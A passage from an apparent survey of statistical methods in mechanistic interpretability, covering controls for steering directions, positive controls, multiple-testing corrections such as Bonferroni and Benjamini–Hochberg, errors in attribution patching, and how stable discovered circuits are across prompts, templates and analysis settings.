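Eftekharizadeh later ran a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules, and it met the criterion for one of the two types of edit. Replacing the activation's value along the direction with its value under the other cue had an effect of 0.00047, with an interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075. This effect passed against both controls in all three repetitions. However, editing along the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as editing along the shuffled one and about twelve times as much as editing along the random one, which could by itself explain the larger effect. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so the direction might have encoded agreement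 instead of the expert's choice. For the other type of edit, erasure, an effect seen on an earlier set of questions disappeared in the final test.

### How closely to match the control

The edit sizes in the fourth model differed even though all the directions had the same length. If an activation is (3, 1), erasing its first coordinate removes 3 and erasing its second removes 1. Matching the lengths of directions therefore doesn't match the edit sizes when the edit depends on the existing activation, though it does when the experimenter adds a fixed vector. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) matched fixed vectors this way, accepting a control only if its stored length equalled the real vector's bit for bit.

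A random vector can be too weak a control, even when it has the same length as the vector being tested. Much of the evidence comes from activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, against 0.175 for a random direction, so the model doesn't respond equally to every disturbance. But a vector made for a different task had an effect of 0.665, so the effect wasn't specific to the intended task. In a Llama model, none of the substitute vectors had a comparable effect.

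Scrambled directions have the opposite weakness, because they can contain much of the real direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much in *SteerCheck*. They built a steering direction against flattery by averaging the differences between 128 pairs of activations, then made 320 scrambled versions by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. They scaled all the directions so that each disturbed the model's output on neutral text by about the same amount.

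If all the differences share a component, randomly flipping their signs cancels most of it but rarely all. The cancellation also shrinks the rest of the vector, so scaling the result back up restores much of the shared component. Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. A quarter of the directions made with random signs had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles), whereas ordinary random directions were almost exactly at right angles to it.

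This overlap affected the test result. None of 320 ordinary random directions matched the real effect, but four scrambled ones exceeded it. The p-value formula above therefore gives 5/321, or 0.016, which is above the study's 0.01 threshold. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the real direction, so scrambling had left them close to the direction they were meant to replace. Luo and colleagues note that the p-value can still be valid if flipping the pairs would make no difference when the claim is false. They recommend publishing the cosines so that readers can see what the scrambling removed.

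The same overlap might account for part of the 61% to 76% in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. A scrambled control that reproduces an effect is strong evidence against a claim only if the control no longer resembles the real direction. Scrambled controls also don't always reproduce the effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering on seven behaviours in four models and found that the real directions worked clearly better than random directions, directions from shuffled labels and directions matched for their effect on unrelated text.

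### Positive controls

A stricter null hypothesis lowers the risk of a false claim but raises the risk of missing a true one. Researchers can check whether a test misses real effects by running it on a positive control, a case where they know the effect is present. If the test misses the known effect, its failure to find another effect is weak evidence that the other effect is absent.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether directions linked to refusing a request in the chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lie within a three-dimensional space of moral concepts. A score near 0 would mean that a direction lies outside the space, and a score near 1 that it lies inside. At the position just before the model's reply, known moral directions, which should have scored high, scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557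 from random directions. A low score for refusal at that position therefore could not show that refusal was separate from morality.

Unrelated directions overlapped by chance because activations at this position vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. In a space that small, any three dimensions capture about √(3/15) ≈ 0.45 of a random direction's length.

A null hypothesis can also become impossible to reject. A common control draws random directions that vary in the same way as the network's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension holds 59% of the variance, so nearly all these directions point along it. Two directions would need a cosine above 0.995 to be more similar than random pairs, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3, where no dimension dominates. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance usually fixes the problem. In one case, though, the refusal direction scored above its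 controls after rescaling but below them after the dominant dimensions were removed, and adjusting the null could not show which result was right.

An outcome measure may be too close to its limit to show an intervention's effect. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between harmful and harmless requests in Llama-3.1-8B, and refusal changed in both directions. The patch did work, since it consistently shifted the model's moral judgements, but the model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so the refusal measure was near its maximum. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, adding text to the model's reasoning that argued for complying changed none of seven refusals. A later test with a graded series of such texts changed six out of ten.

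These cases come from one research programme, and each fault appeared in only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson reports only the faults that the programme caught. The cases show how a real effect can look absent, but not how often this happens.

A positive control should be about as hard to detect as the effect in question. In the positive control for Eftekharizadeh's component search, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the answer. This showed that the method could find a large effect, but not that it could find the much smaller one expected in explanations. Luo and colleagues used a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed all their tests in both models they tried. Because a direction can pass these tests, the failure of the direction against flattery is more informative, although a subtler behaviour would have been a harder check.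 Researchers can run several positive controls, from obvious to barely detectable, and report the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### Counting errors where the mechanism is known

It would be easier to settle which null is strict enough by using networks whose mechanisms are known. A researcher could list true and false mechanism claims about each network, test every claim against each null, and count how often each test accepts a false claim. The share of true claims that a test accepts would be its power. He et al. did this kind of count for claims about success rates, but doing it for claims about what a component computes requires networks with known mechanisms.

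Models with known mechanisms already exist. Tracr compiles programs into transformers, although their weights look quite unlike trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) starts from such programs and trains 85 transformers, more natural than Tracr's, to follow them, so that a known component carries out each step. It also includes one transformer trained on a simplified IOI circuit. Since the programs specify what each step computes as well as where it happens, researchers could use them to test claims known to be false, such as "this head carries the name" when it carries a position.

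Studies on these networks have so far counted other kinds of error. Shi and colleagues ran their tests on correct Tracr circuits, which can reveal wrongly rejected circuits but not wrongly accepted ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three search methods on 16 InterpBench networks. The methods added an average of 0.44, 0.54 and 0.85 false connections per network, and most of their errors were missed connections. These counts involve no null hypothesis or stated significance level. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) planted interactions in a test system and used Tracr's labels as a check, but notes that its planted example assumes few interactions and a candidate list that includes the right ones.

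Geng and colleagues come closest to testing a score that such nulls rely on. In ten InterpBench networks, they compared the known circuit with altered circuits of the same size. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts, the circuit that did worse on new prompts ranked higher on faithfulness in at most 9.3% of pairs in any network. When they used zeros instead, the figure rose to 77.2% in one network. In another it was 71.7%, and the higher-ranked circuit in those pairs matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The known circuit in that network reproduced 99.89% of the answers, so the higher-ranked circuit was the altered one in practically all of those pairs.

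Estimating a test's false-positive rate properly would require many networks. If researchers tested one false claim in each of InterpBench's 86 transformers and the test accepted four, the observed rate would be 4.7%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 12%. Testing more claims per network would improve the estimate less than testing the same number of claims in separate networks, because errors within the same network are likely to be related.

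Error rates from these networks may also be too low for real language models. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by automatic search, using activations patched in from other prompts, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 8.7% of pairs in the InterpBench networks and 18.0% in pretrained language models. The tasks also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to pretraining alone. But a null with a 5% false-positive rate on InterpBench would still need checking on a trained model, perhaps one where researchers had installed a known mechanism.

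## What searching through many components does to error rates

A sweep of GPT-2 small involves 144 tests, one for each attention head. If no head affected the task and the experimenter tested each at level 0.05, about seven would still pass on average (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests were independent, at least one head would pass in more than 99.9% of sweeps. The 5% error rate applies to a head chosen in advance and doesn't limit how often a sweep produces a false claim.

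He and colleagues' certificates allow for the search, but Asiaee's intervals and the tests against random circuits don't. The problem grows quickly as the search widens:

| What the experimenter tests | Number of tests | Expected passes at level 0.05 if nothing has an effect | Typical error in the largest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 7 | 2.6 standard errors |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 515 | 3.9 standard errors |
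| Edges | 32,491 | 1,625 | 4.1 standard errors |

The edge count comes from *Explanation Multiplicity*, which counts each head's query, key and value inputs as separate edges. The last column assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

Real heads rarely have an average effect of exactly zero, because patching nearly any head changes the output a little. With enough prompts, a test would correctly reject the null hypothesis of zero effect for almost all 144 heads. False claims become possible again under a more useful null hypothesis, such as "patching this head moves the logit difference by less than 0.1".

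### The best-looking head

The largest measured effect among many heads is probably due partly to noise, so it tends to overestimate that head's true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the standard error is 0.1 logits and no head has any effect, the largest of 144 estimates will typically be about 0.26 logits. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around that estimate would contain the true value of zero less than 3% of the time.

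Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same problem with 90% intervals. With no real effects, the interval for the winner contained the true value in 0.9% of datasets. Coverage rose to 78% with medium effects and 89% with strong ones, because a candidate far ahead of the others wins in almost every sample, so luck hardly affects the choice. The winner's curse should therefore matter little for the largest effects in a well-studied circuit, and much more for heads near the cut-off for inclusion.

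### Confirming on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another. The chance variation that helped a head get selected doesn't carry over to prompts the search never used, so an ordinary confidence interval on the new prompts is valid again. In many sciences this means giving up part of a fixed dataset, but researchers who build prompts from sentence templates can usually generate more.

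*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how hints in a prompt sway a model's answer. It selects heads on one group of prompts, then patches the top 8 or 16 (7 in one model) together on prompts outside that group.

An experimenter who uses fresh prompts still has to correct for the number of confirmatory tests. If ten heads reach the second stage, none has an effect, and the experimenter tests each at 0.05, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. But the correction is now for ten tests instead of 144.

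Neufeld and colleagues describe sample splitting as one way to get conditional coverage, which means that among all the experiments in which the search picks a particular head, at least 95% of the intervals contain that head's true effect. Another way is to reuse the original data and calculate how the estimate would be distributed given that the search picked this head. This takes fewer prompts, but it requires a mathematical description of the selection rule, which is hard to write down if researchers inspected attention patterns and changed the search along the way. The resulting tests can also have almost no power.

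### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 144 heads and an overall level of 0.05, the cut-off for each head is 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The chance of at least one false claim is no more than the sum of the chances of a false claim for each head, so it is at most 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

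The correction requires fewer extra prompts than many expect. To have an even chance of detecting a given effect with a standard two-sided test, an experimenter needs about 3.3 times as many prompts for 144 heads as for one, and about six times as many for all 32,491 edges. Obtaining trustworthy p-values below the corrected threshold is harder. Bell-curve approximations are least reliable in the extreme tails, and a comparison with randomised controls needs at least 2,879 of them to produce a p-value as small as 0.00035, the threshold for 144 heads.

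Bonferroni's guarantee also averages over good and bad selections. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a real effect among others with none. The corrected 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate was selected. A reader who cares most about the error rate in those cases needs conditional coverage.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) has a different aim. It allows some false claims but limits the false discovery rate, which is their expected share of all the claims asserted. The experimenter sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

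$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{K}$$

and asserts that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value. With five heads and α = 0.05, it might go like this:

| Head | p-value | Cut-off | At or below its own cut-off? | Asserted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.021 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| E | 0.410 | 0.05 | No | No |

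Head C is the last to meet its own cut-off, so A, B and C all pass, even though B narrowly misses its own. D would also pass without correction, and only A would pass with Bonferroni.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) proves that if the tests are independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α times the share of tested claims that are false. This rate is an average over repeated experiments, so a particular list can contain a larger share of errors. The guarantee also applies only to the whole list, so it does not cover an author who reports just the three most interpretable heads from a BH list of 20.

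### Heads tested on the same prompts

In an ordinary sweep, the experimenter patches every head on the same prompts. A prompt that makes the model unusually sensitive to patching will increase many heads' effects at once, so the tests are far from independent.

BH remains valid under a kind of positive dependence called PRDS. Roughly, PRDS requires that when the p-value of a false claim is larger, the other p-values also tend to be larger. Heads in a circuit don't have to meet this condition. Some of the IOI heads make the right answer less likely, so a prompt that strengthens one head's positive effect may also strengthen another's negative effect.

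Under arbitrary dependence, BH's false discovery rate can rise by a factor of up to

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1K \approx \ln K + 0.58$$

For 144 heads the factor is about 5.6, so a nominal rate of 5% could actually be as high as 28%. Only a contrived pattern of dependence would raise it that far. An experimenter who wants a guarantee can divide α by this factor, a correction due to Benjamini and Yekutieli.

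*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this factor by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the claim is false. The gambler's money in the betting method is an example. The paper's procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the last one that satisfies $e_{[k]} \ge K/(k\alpha)$, and accepts the corresponding claim and all those ranked above it.

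The proof is short. If the procedure asserts $R$ claims, each has an e-value $E$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$. Each false claim on the list adds $1/R$ to the share of false claims, which is at most $\alpha E/K$ by that inequality. Since $E$ averages at most 1 for a false claim, each false claim adds at most $\alpha/K$ to the false discovery rate. There are at most $K$ false claims, so the rate is at most $\alpha$. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the e-values are dependent, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence.

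For 144 heads and α = 0.05, the requirements are:

| Procedure | Evidence needed to assert one head alone | Evidence needed from the weakest of ten asserted heads | Valid under any dependence between heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | p ≤ 0.00035 | p ≤ 0.00035 | Yes |
| BH | p ≤ 0.00035 | p ≤ 0.0035 | No |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | p ≤ 0.00006 | p ≤ 0.0006 | Yes |
| e-BH | e ≥ 2,880 | e ≥ 288 | Yes |

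The e-BH procedure also allows more freedom in reporting. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a researcher may pick any set of $S$ claims whose e-values all exceed $K/(S\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, a researcher can report only three heads out of 144 if each has an e-value above 960. No similar result holds for p-values. The guarantee also holds when the researcher stops the experiment at a time that depends on the results.

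E-values have lower power when p-values are trustworthy. For example, the valid conversion $1/\sqrt{p} - 1$ turns a p-value of 0.00035 into an e-value of about 52, far below 2,880. Wang and Ramdas therefore recommend e-values mainly where they arise naturally, as in sequential experiments, or where the assumptions behind a p-value are doubtful. For a one-off sweep with a fixed number of prompts, Bonferroni followed by confirmation on fresh prompts is simpler and equally valid under dependence.

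### What studies correct for

A correction covers only the tests it is applied to, and published corrections often leave out the search over components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* applies BH to 18 results from three kinds of intervention in six models. After the correction, 14 remain significant at 5%, including all six activation-patching results. This accounts for the choice among the 18 reported results, but not for the earlier choice of heads. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) applies BH across the layers of each model when it compares activations for correct and incorrect answers. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so these tests are strongly dependent, though the dependence is probably mostly positive.

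In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) study three families of transformers that predict missing labels in tables, using tests that include removing whole blocks and corrupting the data. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to their 30 headline results jointly, and all 30 remained significant at a 5% false discovery rate.

The check was unlikely to fail, because the list consisted of results that were already significant. BH compares the largest p-value with α itself, so if all 30 are below 0.05, all 30 pass. Biloš and colleagues call the check "a weak sieve" and put more weight on the stricter corrections they applied within each group of tests. They also report that the largest p-value was below 0.001, which would pass Bonferroni for 30 tests too. The 30 results are harder to identify, because the itemised list adds up to 33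 and includes 16 tests of corrupted data, six of which the main results table shows as not significant.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate across the candidate features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and looked for those related to whether a film review was positive.

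The method, Model-X knockoffs, gives each feature a synthetic twin that has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without looking at the labels. A classifier then receives both sets. Each feature's score $W$ is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its twin's weight. A feature with no connection to the label is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. The procedure picks the lowest threshold $t$ at which

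$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

This selected 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%. At most 11 features had equally large negative scores, since 12 would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

A false discovery is a feature that adds no information about the label beyond what the other features contain. A true discovery may still play no part in the model's behaviour, since the label comes from people who rated the reviews and the analysis never changes an activation. Patching the 129 selected features would be a separate experiment with its own errors. The 10% is approximate because Enkhbayar generated the twins from a bell-shaped distribution, while sparse features are often exactly zero. The 383 unselected features may not all be noise, despite the paper's suggestion that they are, since the procedure limits false discoveries but not missed ones.

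### Cheap screening with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or word pieces), the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Researchers often screen components with attribution patching instead, which estimates every effect from a single backward pass. It multiplies the slope of the output measure $M$ at the current activation $a$ by the change $\delta$ that the patch would make:

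$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate is exact only if the output responds linearly. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways the estimate misses important components. First, an attention weight close to 1 barely responds to small changes, so its slope is almost zero even when a full patch would move the attention elsewhere. Second, a component's effects can nearly cancel. If a component adds 1.00 directly and removes 0.95 through later layers, its true effect is 0.05, but overestimating the removal by 5% shrinks the estimated effect to 0.0025.

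Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to curvature in how the rest of the network responds to the patch. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the patched component, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them far worse. The leading part of the error is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output measure. Computing it takes one more backward pass.

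Suppose the output is $a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 8. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, which is 4/4 = 1 here. In a test on Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

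The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

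The correction works well on some tasks but leaves large errors on others, and a single step of it made the Pythia estimates worse. In GPT-2 on the IOI task, one head in layer 4 ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised the head only to 12th. A study that patched only the top 20 heads from the uncorrected screen would not have tested it.

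*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that attribution patching misjudges the same components in similar ways on different prompts of a task, so the errors persist after averaging. With more prompts, a confidence interval around an average attribution score would narrow around the wrong value. Because the errors recur, exact measurements on a few prompts can correct the average scores for other prompts. On factual completions, this correction cut the error in those averages by 75% to 79%.

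*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. In three of five small transformers trained on bracket sequences, attribution scores were negatively correlated with the exact effects, and in Pythia-70m the correlation was 0.05. But the Pythia comparison covers only six blocks of the network, and the output measure was the model's loss. Training drives the slope of the loss towards zero, which makes a method based on slopes less reliable. Training does not have a similar effect on a logit difference, so the failure may be less severe in a typical circuit study.

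Exact patching on new prompts filters out components that attribution patching overrated and removes the winner's curse from the shortlist. The false-positive rate for the shortlisted components then doesn't depend on how accurate the screen was. But components that the screen underrated remain untested, so the experimenter can claim that the confirmed components matter but not that the others don't. To partially check the second claim, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the unselected components and calculate an upper limit on the effect that any of them could have.

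### Choices of metric, layer and threshold

A researcher can also search through ways of analysing a single component. Four output measures, three thresholds and 12 layers make 144 possible analyses, as many as there are heads in GPT-2 small. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that such choices multiply and inflate error rates even if nobody is consciously trying to get a particular result. Corrections can't account for analyses that researchers don't report.

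*Explanation Multiplicity* measured how much these choices matter for IOI in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the study turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and where in the model it lies. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers, while the next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. Fixing the metric reduced the overall flip rate the most, but only from 73% to 59%, and fixing the random sample of prompts hardly changed it. An author who tried several metrics and reported one could therefore have chosen the conclusion without realising it.

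Preregistration limits this freedom. For each model, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed the data split, the layers, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each before computing anything on the held-out data, and then reported every miss. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) publishes a ledger of all its registered predictions, marked as passed, failed or impossible to score. Readers can then count the tests, and both Bonferroni and BH need that count. Both studies recorded their plans in version control, where an author can set the date, so the record is more convincing if an outside service received a copy at the time.

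A preregistered test can still be too easy to pass. McCann set four numerical thresholds in advance, but acknowledges that three were certain to be met when the model was compared with a description built from its own weights. The model missed the fourth, the only substantive one, by a factor of 1.74.

*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes that anyone who submits a circuit as evidence to a regulator should list the defensible settings and report what share of them support the claim. At its loosest tolerance, the required share is 80%, and the IOI statements reached 41%. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and partial results that don't fit in a paper, and where readers can trace each claim to the experiments it depends on. Failed searches recorded there would help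 others estimate how many candidates researchers tried before publishing a circuit. The platform's value would depend on researchers posting the searches that found nothing.

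## Whether a result extends beyond the prompts and settings tested

A 5% error rate or a 95% interval applies to the population of prompts and patches that the experimenter sampled from. In most patching studies, that population is whatever a program can produce by inserting names into a few sentence templates. A claim about "the IOI circuit" covers a wider population, because people can word the task in other ways, and another laboratory might corrupt the prompts or replace activations differently.

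### 1,000 prompts from ten templates

Suppose an experimenter writes ten IOI templates and fills each with 100 sets of names. The patch succeeds on 930 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the claim covers only those ten templates, the experimenter can treat the results as independent, and the confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.91 to 0.95. If the claim covers IOI sentences in general, the ten templates are a small sample, and prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

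Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For $n$ prompts with $m$ from each template, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 1,000 prompts are worth 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 92. The interval widens to roughly 0.88 to 0.98 and no longer excludes 0.9. A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme. With an overall success rate of 93%, it means that the rates for individual templates have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points.

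Generating more prompts from the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. With 10,000 prompts from the ten templates, it is 99, and it cannot exceed 10/0.1 = 100. With 1,000 prompts from 100 templates, it is 526.

He and colleagues used 12 templates for IOI. If a patch worked on all 12, and the templates were a random sample of wordings, the 95% lower limit on the share of wordings where it works would be $0.05^{1/12}$, or about 78%. Even that limit is too high, because researchers write templates by hand instead of sampling them at random. The certificates cover only prompts from the generator. To claim more, an experimenter can compute one score per template and treat the templates as the sample, or hold out some templates for the final test.

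### New samples, different edges

The list of components in a circuit can also change with the sample. To measure how much, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a gradient estimate instead of exact patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

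Averages can still be reliable with this much variation. Over 1,000 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of under 2% of the mean. But a search then has to include or exclude each of thousands of edges, and many lie so close to the cut-off that a small error changes the decision.

Méloux and colleagues then reran a whole circuit search on altered datasets, using three models and three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (such as choosing "is" or "are"). They searched with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that scores edges by averaging the slope over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. An index of 0.56 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their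 edges.

The published averages don't all cover the same tasks, because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject–verb agreement. The last two columns give averages for the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments include:

| What changed | Overlap, published average | Overlap, shared combinations | Prompts where circuit and model disagree, shared combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
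| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 0.43 | 38% |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than drawing new ones. In Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, circuits found on resampled prompts disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits found on new datasets. Resampling with replacement leaves out about a third of the prompts, which hardly explains the gap. The experiments may have differed in some other way, such as circuit size, so the table is poor evidence about which change matters most.

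Stability also varied between tasks. In GPT-2 small, all 100 resampled datasets gave the same circuit for subject–verb agreement, while the average overlap for IOI was 0.67. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

Analysis settings had large effects too. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 edges and another produced a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared only three edges, although they disagreed with the full model at similar rates, each on about a fifth of prompts. The IOI circuits in the same comparison had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so differences between them are weak evidence about how the model does the task.

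Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small by varying the data and settings together, and the circuits overlapped a good deal. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A study could report how often each edge appears, to separate claims about this small core from claims about edges that appear less often.

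Some of the instability comes from the search method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation, even if most of that change happens at one end of the path. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the slope is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the slope is 5. EAP-IG gives 3 × 1.0 = 3. Multiplying each slope by the change in its own step gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is closer to the real contribution.

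Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, uses the second calculation. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each sample. Across four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. An unstable edge list can therefore reflect noisy scoring as well as properties of the network.

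### New wordings, different circuits

A better scoring method doesn't remove the effect of templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which used several templates. The circuits fell into two groups that matched groups of templates. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group. Template dependence also appeared on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues that traced IOI circuits by a different method and also found that they cluster by template.

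This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. The results probably differ because they averaged edge scores over a dataset before choosing a circuit. If half the prompts use one set of edges and half use another, the averaged circuit will contain both sets every time. It will look stable even though it doesn't describe the computation on any single prompt. The paraphrases may also have been milder than the changes of template.

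Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every template. They used one prompt to find a circuit for encouraging plural verbs, but when they patched it on another prompt, the model favoured singular verbs. Training models with sparse weights, which tends to give smaller circuits, did not clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

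These results support naming the templates in any claim about "the circuit for agreement" and testing the claim on templates that weren't used in the search. They don't give a value of $\rho$ for the effective sample size, because Wu and colleagues compared lists of edges rather than the success rates of a fixed patch.

### Prompts with extreme scores

A circuit that is faithful on average can still score terribly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues consider this kind of variation largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness as

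$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{change in the circuit's output}}{\text{change in the model's output}}\,\right|$$

where both changes are from the corrupted to the clean prompt. As with recovery, a small denominator inflates the score. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, $U$ is 20, although the circuit is off by only 0.2. One real prompt scored 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit.

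The worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the model's output barely changed. When errors were not divided by that change, they tended to be larger where the output changed more. Small denominators only partly explained the worst scores. On prompts with a weak effect, importance was also spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size left out a larger share of it.

An experimenter therefore shouldn't reject a mechanism claim because of a few enormous ratios. Prompts on which the model clearly prefers one answer and the circuit prefers the other still count against the claim, so a study should also report the error before division and the share of answers that changed.

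### Different edges, same behaviour

Makou and colleagues' 75 copying circuits differed in their edges but seemed to capture one mechanism. Part of the evidence comes from repeating searches with equally common words and testing each circuit on the other searches' data. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet across the five models, circuits' performance on another search's data was within about 2% of their performance on their own.

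Average overlap between these repeated searches ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, so even the most stable model fell just short of Méloux and colleagues' threshold. A strict overlap rule would therefore reject circuits that are interchangeable in practice.

To check that circuits could fail the test, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One opening symbol meant that the model should copy its answer from the prompt, and another meant that it should answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In the main experiment, by contrast, edges specific to one level of word frequency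 gave 81% to 97% as much benefit at other levels as at their own.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since searches with rare words kept more edges.

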